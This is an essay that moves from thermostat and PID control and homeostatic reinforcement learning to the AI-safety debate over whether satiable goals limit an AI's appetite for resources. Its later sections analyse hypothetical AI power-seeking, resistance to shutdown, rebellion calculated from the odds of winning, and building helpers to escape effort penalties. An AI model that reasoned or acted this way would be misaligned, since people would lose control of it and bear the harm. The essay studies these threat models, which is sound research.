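| 18°C | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 17°C | 9 | 12.25 | 21.25 |

The best temperature to hold is 18°C, although the set point is 20°C and the heater could reach it. This is the economic stopping rule again, with comfort as the benefit and heating as the cost. Because the penalties are squared, the best temperature is below 20°C however small the penalty on effort is. With r = 25, letting the temperature fall 0.1°C below the set point adds only 0.01 to the error penalty and reduces the heating penalty by about 0.5.

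When holding a level takes no effort, a penalty on effort only slows the approach to the set point. For example, the level of a water tank may change only when a pump runs. For such a tank, with q = 1, Lall's formulas reduce to P² = P + r, and the best controller corrects a share 1/P of the remaining error at each step. It corrects all of the error at once if effort isn't penalized (r = 0), half of it if r = 2, and a quarter if r = 12. In each case the level converges to the set point.

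When a controller's objective penalizes effort, the best action is still proportional to the error, so an error a thousand times larger calls for a thousand times the effort. The equipment, not the penalty, sets the upper limit on effort.

### When the target is out of reach

An integral term can cause trouble when the equipment reaches its limit. Suppose the heater in the example can add at most 0.6 degrees every ten minutes. The room gets stuck at 16°C, and the controller adds another 4 to its sum of errors every ten minutes. After a day the sum is 576. If k_i is 0.05, the integral term alone comes to 28.8 degrees of heat every ten minutes, 48 times what the heater can supply.

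If the weather then warms to 18°C, the heater could easily hold the room at 20°C. But the sum is still very large, and it shrinks only while the room is too warm. The heater therefore stays at full power for about another day, and the room reaches nearly 24°C.

Engineers call this integrator windup. Åström and Murray simulate it in a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that full throttle can barely overcome it. The car gets back to its set speed 20 seconds after the hill begins, but the throttle stays fully open, so the car goes well over that speed before settling about 15 seconds later. In a chemical plant, windup can overheat a batch during start-up, and Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* warns that this could ruin the product if the reaction gives off heat.

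One simple fix is for the controller to stop adding up errors while the equipment is at its limit, and another is to cap the sum. Åström and Murray use a third, feeding the difference between the commanded and the delivered effort back into the sum to keep the command close to what the equipment can do. In their simulation, this eliminates the overshoot.

Windup shows that a set point alone doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. The proof that integral action removes the error completely assumes that the controller's output settles at some value, which never happens with a weak heater. The growing command does limited damage only because the heater can't exceed its maximum output. If the controller could order another heater whenever the command got too large, and its thermometer were stuck at 16°C, it would keep ordering heaters forever.

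### Agents that learn to stay near a set point

An engineer has to work out a PID controller's rule in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to get as much reward as it can. In many such systems, more of the rewarded thing always earns more reward.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward differently, as a model of how animals learn to meet their needs. Let h_i be the level of some internal quantity, such as blood sugar, and h_i* its set point. The agent's "drive" measures how far it is from all its set points:

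D(H) = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. If both are 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose an agent has one need, with a set point of 100 and a current level of 80, and each meal adds 15. With n = m, the first meal reduces the drive from 20 to 5, which gives a reward of 15. The second raises the level to 110, so the drive rises from 5 to 10 and the reward is −5. The reward from a meal therefore depends on how hungry the agent is.

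Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its total deviation from the set point, but only if it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent that gorged until it was 100 units too full and then starved back to the set point would lose 100 and regain 100, so it would have no reason to avoid the detour. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, the agent regains only 90 and the detour leaves it with a net loss of 10.

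A small addition to the reward can move the stopping point or remove it. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to each meal, and their simulated agent settles above its set point. In the example here, each meal past the set point loses 15, so a bonus of 20 would keep the agent eating forever. The penalty has to grow faster than the excess to prevent that, as it does with one need when n is larger than m.

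Designers also choose whether to penalize excess. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an alternative in which only shortage counts, on the grounds that a sated agent wouldn't deliberately make itself hungry again. This seems more natural for many goals, but an agent that isn't penalized for a surplus has a reason to build one if it might run short later.

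Simulated agents have learned to behave as the theory predicts. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent kept two resources near their set points however long the simulation ran. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews versions that use large neural networks and one that controls a real robot. In one set of simulations, agents rewarded only for internal balance learned to move their whole bodies to reach food.

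Metoyer (2026) reports a less encouraging result in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Agents in a small simulated world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They were also rewarded for relieving three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew back over time, but relieving them could never earn more than 0.75 in total, because the drive started at that level. Finishing the task could earn more on every layout Metoyer checked.

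The limit on reward reduced pointless repetition in some conditions. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus that agents could collect again and again, all 20 agents did so, picking up objects about 297 times per attempt. None of the 40 agents trained the same way with the limited reward got stuck in such a loop. But when one common training setting was switched on and needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents got stuck, although looping earned them less than finishing the task would have.

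Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The best strategy was still to finish the task, using the reset once or twice, but the agents failed to learn it. They kept their needs low and otherwise acted almost at random. In a further test, all 20 agents learned the task when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 of 20 did when the penalty was 0.01. A limited reward therefore caps what an agent can gain, but the agent may still repeat itself endlessly or neglect its task, especially if it can satisfy its needs too easily.

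### Four features that produce restraint

The controllers that stop reliably have some or all of these features:

- **A two-sided target.** Too much counts as an error, just as too little does.
- **Priced effort.** Each action adds to the cost that the controller minimizes.
- **A fixed range of actions.** The heater has a maximum power, and the controller can't raise it.
- **No planning over ways to gain new means.** The controller never compares its present equipment with equipment it could get.

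An ordinary thermostat has only the last two in full. It applies no penalty to effort, since it runs the heater at full power even when the room is half a degree too cold. It also does nothing to cool a room that is too warm. It stops heating because the room has reached the target temperature, and it leaves the heater off when the sun keeps the room warm enough. But its inability to acquire a second heater is a different kind of limit, and doesn't show whether it would acquire one if it could.

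The system above a controller may also lack these features. Åström and Murray describe factories in which higher-level programs send set points to the PID controllers below them. Each PID controller may hold its temperature or pressure at the set point while the program above keeps raising production.

### Controllers that plan ahead

Many modern controllers plan ahead. In model predictive control, described in *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019), the controller uses forecasts to plan its actions over a fixed number of future periods, and makes a new plan in each period. If a heater is too weak to keep a room at its set point on a cold night, the controller can warm the room above that point in the afternoon.

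A controller that plans ahead can use less energy than one that doesn't. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) cites a field study in which a predictive controller used 26 to 49% less energy to heat and cool a home than an on-off controller did. Planning can also make reserves smaller. A hot-water tank is a store of heat, and a controller that can't predict demand has to keep it hot all the time. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which planning cut energy use by 11% and cost by 24% compared with a constant high set point. A planner with poor forecasts, though, might need a larger reserve.

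These planners manage equipment that somebody else has chosen, which also limits how far ahead they can usefully plan. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) used real Danish electricity prices and found that a controller running an energy store needed only a 60-hour forecast to make the same decisions as one that was given all the prices in advance. Presumably a store of fixed size fills up or runs empty often enough that next week's prices don't affect today's decisions.

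If a planner could acquire equipment, its decision to do so could depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the weak heater leaves the room at 16°C and heating itself carries no penalty. The squared error then adds 16 to the total penalty every ten minutes. Ordering a second heater for a penalty of 1,000 would reduce the total only after about eleven hours. With the same set point and the same initial heater, a controller that looks six hours ahead will never order a second, while one that looks a day ahead will order it at once.

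The two-sided target doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the temperature and not to the number of heaters. Once the room is warm enough, the planner might still order a third heater in case the others break down. If heaters were free, it could keep adding spares for ever smaller gains in reliability, much as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips. An engineer could stop it by putting a price on each heater, setting a target for the number of heaters in the house, or leaving the ordering to people.

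## Whether a limited goal limits the appetite for resources

A planner whose only goal is to keep one room warm can fully satisfy that goal, but it might still keep adding spare heaters if they were free. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how general this problem is. Some expect an AI with a modest goal to need only modest resources, while others expect almost any goal to lead a sufficiently capable AI to take whatever it can reach.

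### Goals that a small share can meet

Satisficing, as Herbert Simon described it in the 1950s, is mainly a rule about searching. In one of his examples, someone selling a house sets a price she would accept and takes the first offer that reaches it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, thinks a sensibly designed AI would similarly deal with each of its many goals well enough and move on, instead of combining them into one number to maximize.

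Simon also expected people's standards to change with experience. The seller raises her price if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. An AI that adjusted its standards the same way might soon raise them beyond a modest level if it kept meeting them easily.

Bostrom's idea of resource-satiable values concerns the goal itself. He contrasts such values with theories like hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by its total pleasure minus its total pain. On that view, one more happy mind adds as much value to a world of ten billion as to a world of ten, so more resources are always useful.

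A value that can be fully satisfied may need only a small share of a very large economy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would take about $300 trillion a year, more than the whole world produced. If the economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, the guarantee would take only 5% of output. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only a little about animals. She allows factory farming while the economy is small but discourages it once the economy is rich enough, whereas a planner who cares nothing for animals never discourages it.

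An agent that wants resources without limit can still fully satisfy a value it cares about only slightly, as long as doing so takes few resources.

### Why a limited goal might not be enough

Bostrom doesn't think that giving an AI a satiable goal is enough to limit its appetite for resources. Besides the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, he considers several other such goals in *Superintelligence*. An AI that wants at least a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more. One that wants exactly a million has no reason to make extra, but it can keep recounting them or build more computers to work out whether it has overlooked a mistake. A target of anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help much either, because the AI's memories of making any paperclips might be false.

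This argument assumes only that the agent prefers a slightly higher chance of success to a slightly lower one. Gallow describes a related tendency in *Instrumental Divergence*, finding that even agents with randomly selected desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss satiable desires in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a diver whose air runs out will fight to reach the surface, but nobody at the surface keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters. The same person may still want to make the world better for as long as she sees easy ways to do it, so her desires as a whole are not satiable even though her desire for oxygen is. Yudkowsky and Soares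 expect an AI to have many complicated preferences, and a single one that is hard to satisfy would be enough to make it want more.

Their other argument is that an AI might use resources to defend what it has achieved. An AI whose only goal was to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. If its goal was to keep the car red forever, it might prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

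Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI with a limited goal could still be dangerous. It might need a whole solar system to reach that goal, or see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. Since its work would start on Earth, it might make the planet uninhabitable long before it had enough.

### What one more unit is worth

These arguments give reasons to want more, but not how much more. Suppose that achieving the goal is worth 1 to an agent, that failing is worth 0, and that each unit of resources halves the chance of failure. The *n*th unit then adds (1/2)ⁿ to the expected value. If each unit costs *c*, measured as a share of the goal's value, the agent should keep going as long as

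(1/2)ⁿ > c.

The sixth unit adds 0.016, which is more than the 0.01 subtracted for taking it. The seventh would add only 0.008, so the agent stops at six.

Resources may also help more slowly. If the chance of failure with *n* units is 1/n, one more unit adds

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)).

At the same cost of 0.01, the agent now stops at ten.

| Cost of each unit | Stops at, if each unit halves the chance of failure | Stops at, if the chance of failure is 1/n |
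|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 10 |
| One millionth | 19 | 1,000 |
| One trillionth | 39 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

The goal is the same throughout the table, so an agent's appetite depends on costs and returns as well as on its goal. The simplified calculation of how much fat an animal should carry followed the same pattern, because the best amount had no upper limit when there was no danger from predators. A real animal would still have other costs, such as the energy needed to carry the fat.

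Bostrom's argument is right about the bottom row, where the agent never stops, but it is much weaker for the other rows. When each check catches half of the remaining mistakes, even a cost of one trillionth limits the agent to 39 units. When returns fall slowly, the agent also stops, but it may first take far more than people could spare, so a proof that an agent would eventually stop is not enough to show that it is safe.

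The claim about one unsatisfied preference can be tested by giving the agent in the middle column a second, weak desire that never levels off, adding 0.001 × ln(1 + r) to its value when it has r units. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, the agent still stops at six, because the extra desire adds too little value to justify a seventh. At a cost of one millionth per unit, it stops at about 1,000 instead of 19. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the least satiable preference can come to determine the total, but it does so only when the cost per unit is low enough.

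### Which costs would remain

The dispute therefore depends largely on how easily a very capable AI could acquire resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be very easy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they observe that a smarter and better-equipped agent can get more done with the same effort. They ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. Someone who says yes still wanted more but had been avoiding the effort.

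Better technology wouldn't remove every drawback of using more resources, though. A computer that checks paperclips can't work on anything else at the same time, so an agent with several goals gives up progress on one when it keeps checking another. This limits how much it devotes to each goal, but not the total it uses. Taking resources may also provoke people to fight back. If each additional unit brought a one-in-a-million chance that someone would shut the agent down and ruin its goal, the agent in the middle column would stop at 19 units, even if taking more had no other drawback.

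Whether shutdown matters to an AI depends on its goal. An AI that only had to make a million paperclips, and has made them, may have little to lose, because the paperclips will still be there after someone turns it off. An AI that has to make a million every year would lose all its future production, so it has a reason not to risk a fight over the tiny chance that it has miscounted this year's batch. But it also has a reason to make sure in advance that nobody can turn it off, which an AI with a one-off goal might not have.

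A deadline can do more to limit the appetite for resources. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk. After delivering it, though, the AI might still want to check that it had succeeded, since it could bring more if it had failed. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the AI does after that can affect whether it succeeds. A deadline also weakens the argument that an AI would need resources for defence. An AI that wants a car to be red at noon on Friday has no reason to prepare for aliens who arrive later.

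A deadline isn't a complete solution, because an agent that can doubt its memory can also doubt its clock. It might keep checking in case the ten minutes aren't over. A deadline also doesn't limit what a very fast AI might do before the time is up.

Designers can also build a penalty into the goal itself, for example by subtracting a little value for every unit of energy the AI uses. Like the penalty on effort in an engineer's controller, this penalty would stay the same however cheap energy became. Bostrom allows for such a penalty when he says that an AI will keep going unless its goal penalizes wide-ranging effects on the world. Those effects are hard to measure in a way that matches what people care about.

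### When taking more means a fight

A satiable goal can make an AI less willing to take risks, even if the AI would always prefer slightly more resources. According to the abstract of Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, whether an AI attacks depends on how it compares cooperation with a successful attack and a failed one. Shulman suggests that if people can't make AI reliably safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands they can satisfy with few resources.

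Suppose an AI can get 95% of what it wants by cooperating. If it rebels, it gets 100% if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it should rebel only if its chance of winning is above 95%. Now suppose another AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, and would get one unit by cooperating, a million by rebelling and winning, and nothing by losing. It should rebel if its chance of winning is above one in a million.

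This protection works best against an AI that might lose if it rebelled. An AI that was 99.9% certain to win would rebel in either case, unless cooperation already gave it nearly everything it wanted.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to get less value from each additional unit of resources. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If its real goals turned out to be harmful, people could often pay it not to rebel. Its goal does not have to be satiable. For example, an agent that values money by its square root would take the $40, because √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is 5, but it would still prefer more money to less, however much it had.

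### The lazy agent and its helper

Penalizing effort may fail if an agent can get somebody else to do the work. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a harder-working mind to do all her work. A lazy AI might do the same, or rewrite itself to be less lazy, if that took little enough effort.

Suppose a job would take a lazy AI ten hours of its own computing time. It could instead build a tireless helper in two hours, and the helper would use another thousand hours on the job. If the AI counts only its own hours, it should build the helper. If it counts the helper's hours as well, it should do the job itself, because ten is less than 1,002.

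The designer has to make the AI count all the resources it causes others to use, which is hard because the AI can cause that use indirectly. It might persuade a company to build a helper, or publish a design for one that someone else follows. But a helper might make mistakes or interfere with the AI's other goals, so an AI that took these risks into account would sometimes do better without one.

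Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI would stay lazy, even if training could make it lazy at first. They think pushing towards an outcome is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a prediction about how minds develop, and the example of the lazy person doesn't establish it.

### Whether satisficers would become maximizers

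A satisficer might not even need a helper. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, reaches a certain level. Because a maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, having one do the job is at least as good, by the satisficer's own measure U, as having a satisficer do it:

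E(U, with a maximizer) ≥ E(U, with a satisficer).

If reaching the required level takes a complicated plan, the easiest way to carry it out may be to become a maximizer.

One reader offered an example based on a game show. Sally wants an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down he offers her ten. As a satisficer, Sally would have to take the nine, so before the toss she expects

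½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

As a maximizer, she would wait for the ten and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So she can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer, or at least by committing herself in advance to act like one.

The example works because Sally's target is exactly the best she can do. If she had wanted 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. When a target is easy to reach, Armstrong's argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable plan among many. That is still a problem, because a satisficer has no reason to avoid that plan. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that stops searching when it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. The first such plan it thinks of might be to maximize the chance of success, using all the resources that requires.

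Armstrong's agent can also accept a bad gamble. One reader points out that a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips. An agent with a target of nine expected paperclips could therefore take the gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with none.

Several readers wanted to put the limit inside the goal, so that Sally would gain nothing from paperclips after the ninth and almost nothing from the gamble. As Armstrong replied, this agent is already an expected utility maximizer, but its utility has an upper bound. It might go on counting its nine paperclips, so limiting the goal doesn't solve the problem of endless checking. If the search is limited instead, it remains undetermined which of the acceptable plans the agent will choose.

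### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that addresses the second of these problems by choosing at random from a restricted set of plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money.

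Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that someone relatively safe, such as a human trader, would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by how well they achieve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of a million trading plans, and the most profitable one crashes the market and does $1 trillion of damage. The trader would choose that plan one time in a million, for an average of $1 million of damage. A maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100,000 most profitable plans, so it would choose the crash one time in 100,000, for an average of $10 million of damage. That is ten times the trader's average but a hundred-thousandth of the maximizer's.

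The general result is that

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm from the base distribution.

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of, because keeping the top fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. The same bound limits delegation. If human traders almost never build a maximizer to trade for them, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will build one at most ten times as often.

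The main objection is that this protection weakens as the task gets harder. Suppose only one human plan in a million would cure a certain disease. To have a good chance of choosing such a plan, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million. It could then be a million times as likely as a person to choose a catastrophic plan. If a person would choose a catastrophic plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer could choose one every time.

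The bound also has to cover whole plans. An agent that made 20 choices, each time picking from the better half of the options, could make a particular sequence of choices 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Each step might look ordinary while the whole plan was one that no person would follow. It also isn't clear how to build a quantilizer with current methods. A reply in a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training one an open problem.

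### Agents that aim for a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, in which an agent aims to meet a target, called an "aspiration", instead of ranking plans by how much they achieve. The target might be an expected total of ten paperclips.

To see how this works with one quantity, suppose that a small workshop would make eight paperclips on average, a larger workshop twelve, and a factory forty. The agent can reach an expected total of ten by choosing between the two workshops with equal probability. It could also choose the factory one time in sixteen and the small workshop the rest of the time, since

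1/16 × 40 + 15/16 × 8 = 10.

Both methods meet the target, but an agent using the second sometimes builds a factory. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, therefore adds criteria for choosing the two actions the agent mixes. For example, the designer could tell the agent to prefer actions that use less energy. Heitzig also widens the target from a single value to a range, which gives the agent more ways to meet it.

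The agent has to update its target as it goes. Suppose it wants ten paperclips by the evening, and it gets either seven or one in the morning with equal probability. It can aim for three in the afternoon after a good morning and nine after a bad one, and so expect ten either way. It could also aim for six in both cases, which would give a total of thirteen or seven, and ten on average. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues handles several quantities at once, such as paperclips and pollution. The combinations the agent can reach may form a complicated shape, so the algorithm approximates it with triangles or their equivalents in more dimensions. At each step, the algorithm sets the next target to one the agent can still reach, which guarantees that the agent meets the original target on average.

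The argument about certainty is weaker against an agent whose target is an expected total of ten. Once its plan has that expected total, it cannot score higher. Its estimate may be wrong, but it gains nothing by becoming more certain unless its target includes certainty.

However, the target doesn't rule out dangerous ways of meeting it. The agent could make ten paperclips by building a maximizer that happens to make ten on average, unless its safety criteria counted against that. Most of the protection therefore has to come from those criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic, and an agent that tried to maximize one of them could bring back the original problem. The guarantee also assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

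Heitzig's later work returns to a form of maximization but changes what the agent maximizes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) explores agents that must increase people's power to pursue their own goals and manage the balance of power between people and AI. Such an agent could take on a large task and still leave alone the resources people need, if its measure of human power were good.

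## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

Heitzig and Potham's agent needs a measure of people's power. Earlier papers defined an agent's own power and used the definition to prove that most goals give an agent reason to keep or increase its power. The disagreement is about what the proofs assume and whether real systems are similar enough to the agents in them, not about the mathematics.

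### States, rewards and power

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the world as a finite set of states, like the positions in a board game. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. At each step the agent collects the reward for its current state and takes an action, which moves it to a new state. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the largest discounted total.

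Let V(s) be the largest total an agent can expect if it starts in state s, and R(s) the reward for s itself. The power of s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over a range of possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

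Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so it gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which gives it 2/3 on average. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1).

Power in this sense has diminishing returns. Adding one option to n existing ones increases power by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 0.17 for the second option and less than 0.01 for the eleventh. If an agent had to give up 0.01 for each option before it knew what it wanted, it should stop at nine options.

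### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

The average depends on which goals it includes. If every goal gave its highest reward to being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also take any list of rewards, assign them to the states in every possible order, and count how many of the resulting goals make each action best.

Suppose an agent can stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue, which lets it choose between B and C. The rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1.

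| A (stop) | B (continue) | C (continue) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Continue |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Continue |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Continue |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Continue |

Continuing is best in four of the six cases. The proof starts with any goal for which stopping is best. A has the highest reward under that goal, so swapping the rewards of A and B, or of A and C, gives a goal for which continuing is best. Each goal for which stopping is best therefore has two counterparts for which continuing is best.

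If the goal is satiable and two of the three outcomes satisfy it completely, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which can be assigned to the outcomes in only three ways.

| A (stop) | B (continue) | C (continue) | If continuing is free | If continuing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Tie | Stop |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Tie | Stop |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Continue | Continue |

The theorem still holds when continuing carries no penalty, because it compares how often each option is strictly better. Continuing is strictly better in one case, and the two options tie in the other two. But a small penalty for continuing breaks both ties in favor of stopping, which is then best in two of the three cases.

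This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cost breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. In the first row, the three outcomes are now worth 1, 0.9 and −0.1. Swapping the values of A and B would make stopping worth 0.9 and continuing worth 1, but no goal in this example has those values, because only continuing has a cost.

With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, a penalty of 0.1 for continuing would change nothing, because the outcomes differ by at least 1. Small penalties matter most when many outcomes are equally good. Suppose there are 100 outcomes behind "continue" and still only one behind "stop". A small penalty for continuing then makes stopping best in 79% of the shuffles if 80 of the 101 outcomes satisfy the goal, but in 1% if only one does.

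It also matters whether a cost is one-time or recurring. Some of Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable results concern agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. A one-time cost, however large, does not change that average, so for these agents the 0.1 in the table would have to be a running cost, such as electricity.

For agents of this kind, Turner and colleagues prove that most shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown whenever shutdown is a single state and the agent could otherwise settle in several others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in one final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

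The most powerful option isn't always the one that most goals favour. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three possible end states and another leads to two of the same three. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is best for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the first takes longer to reach the end states those goals favour.

### A model with resources in it

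*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an older model that includes resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions. An agent uses resources to act in a region, and some actions produce new resources. The agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. The model can be used to study whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care what happens there, even if people live in it.

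Whether the agent takes resources from the region depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need some resources to start but returns them all and produces more, such as building solar panels. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan includes taking resources from the region. If the extra resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan includes taking resources from the region.

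A satiable goal can fall between these two results. Suppose an agent wants two lamps lit and already has enough energy for both. Taking more energy wouldn't set back its goal, so some of its best plans include taking more and others don't. If it wanted as many lamps lit as possible, all its best plans would include taking more.

Now suppose the agent cares a little about the region and would lose at most 5 units of value by disturbing it. If the extra resources are worth 8 units elsewhere, every best plan disturbs the region, but if they are worth only 3, the theorem doesn't apply.

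In a toy version, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and it uses energy to turn 0s into 1s in the regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, provided the regions it does care about have at least as many 0s as that region has bits. This condition ensures that the agent doesn't run out of uses for energy.

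Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would take the Earth's resources even though space has far more energy, unless taking them used more resources than it gained. They think that exception is unlikely, since each square metre of land gets around ten million joules of sunlight a day. In their model, an agent trades with others only as long as trade brings in more resources than force would.

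The proofs assume that the agent optimizes perfectly and that more resources never harm it. The model treats everyone else as part of the environment, so it covers resistance from other people only if the agent can already predict how they will respond.

### Agents that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and requires only that it be retargetable. Roughly, whenever a retargetable agent's settings lead it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes, shuffling those settings would lead it to choose from a larger set instead. If n different shuffles do this, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

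Many kinds of agent meet this condition. Suppose Pac-Man can run into a ghost on the left, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. An agent that always picks the outcome it values least will avoid the ghost for most ways of shuffling its values among the three outcomes, just as an agent that picks the best one will. An agent that chooses an outcome at random avoids the ghost two times out of three. The tendency arises because there are more outcomes on the right, so it doesn't require an agent to want power or even understand it.

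The result also covers satisficers. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. In two of the six shuffles the ghost is worth 0, so the agent always avoids it. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are both good enough, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. These ties are like the ones in the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and something small could break them. Herbert Simon's kind of satisficer would choose the ghost in four of the shuffles if it considered the ghost first.

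Turner and Tadepalli also prove the tendency for quantilizers, but only for those whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gets its safety from a base distribution that makes dangerous plans rare.

Some agents aren't retargetable because they aren't capable enough. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Changing the rewards outside that room can't make it leave, because it never finds them. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that the agents they produce will then tend to seek power. If so, we can't infer much about stronger systems from weak ones that don't accumulate resources, because the weak ones may just be unable to.

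### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They consider all the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assume it has learned one of them at random.

Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its behaviour during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

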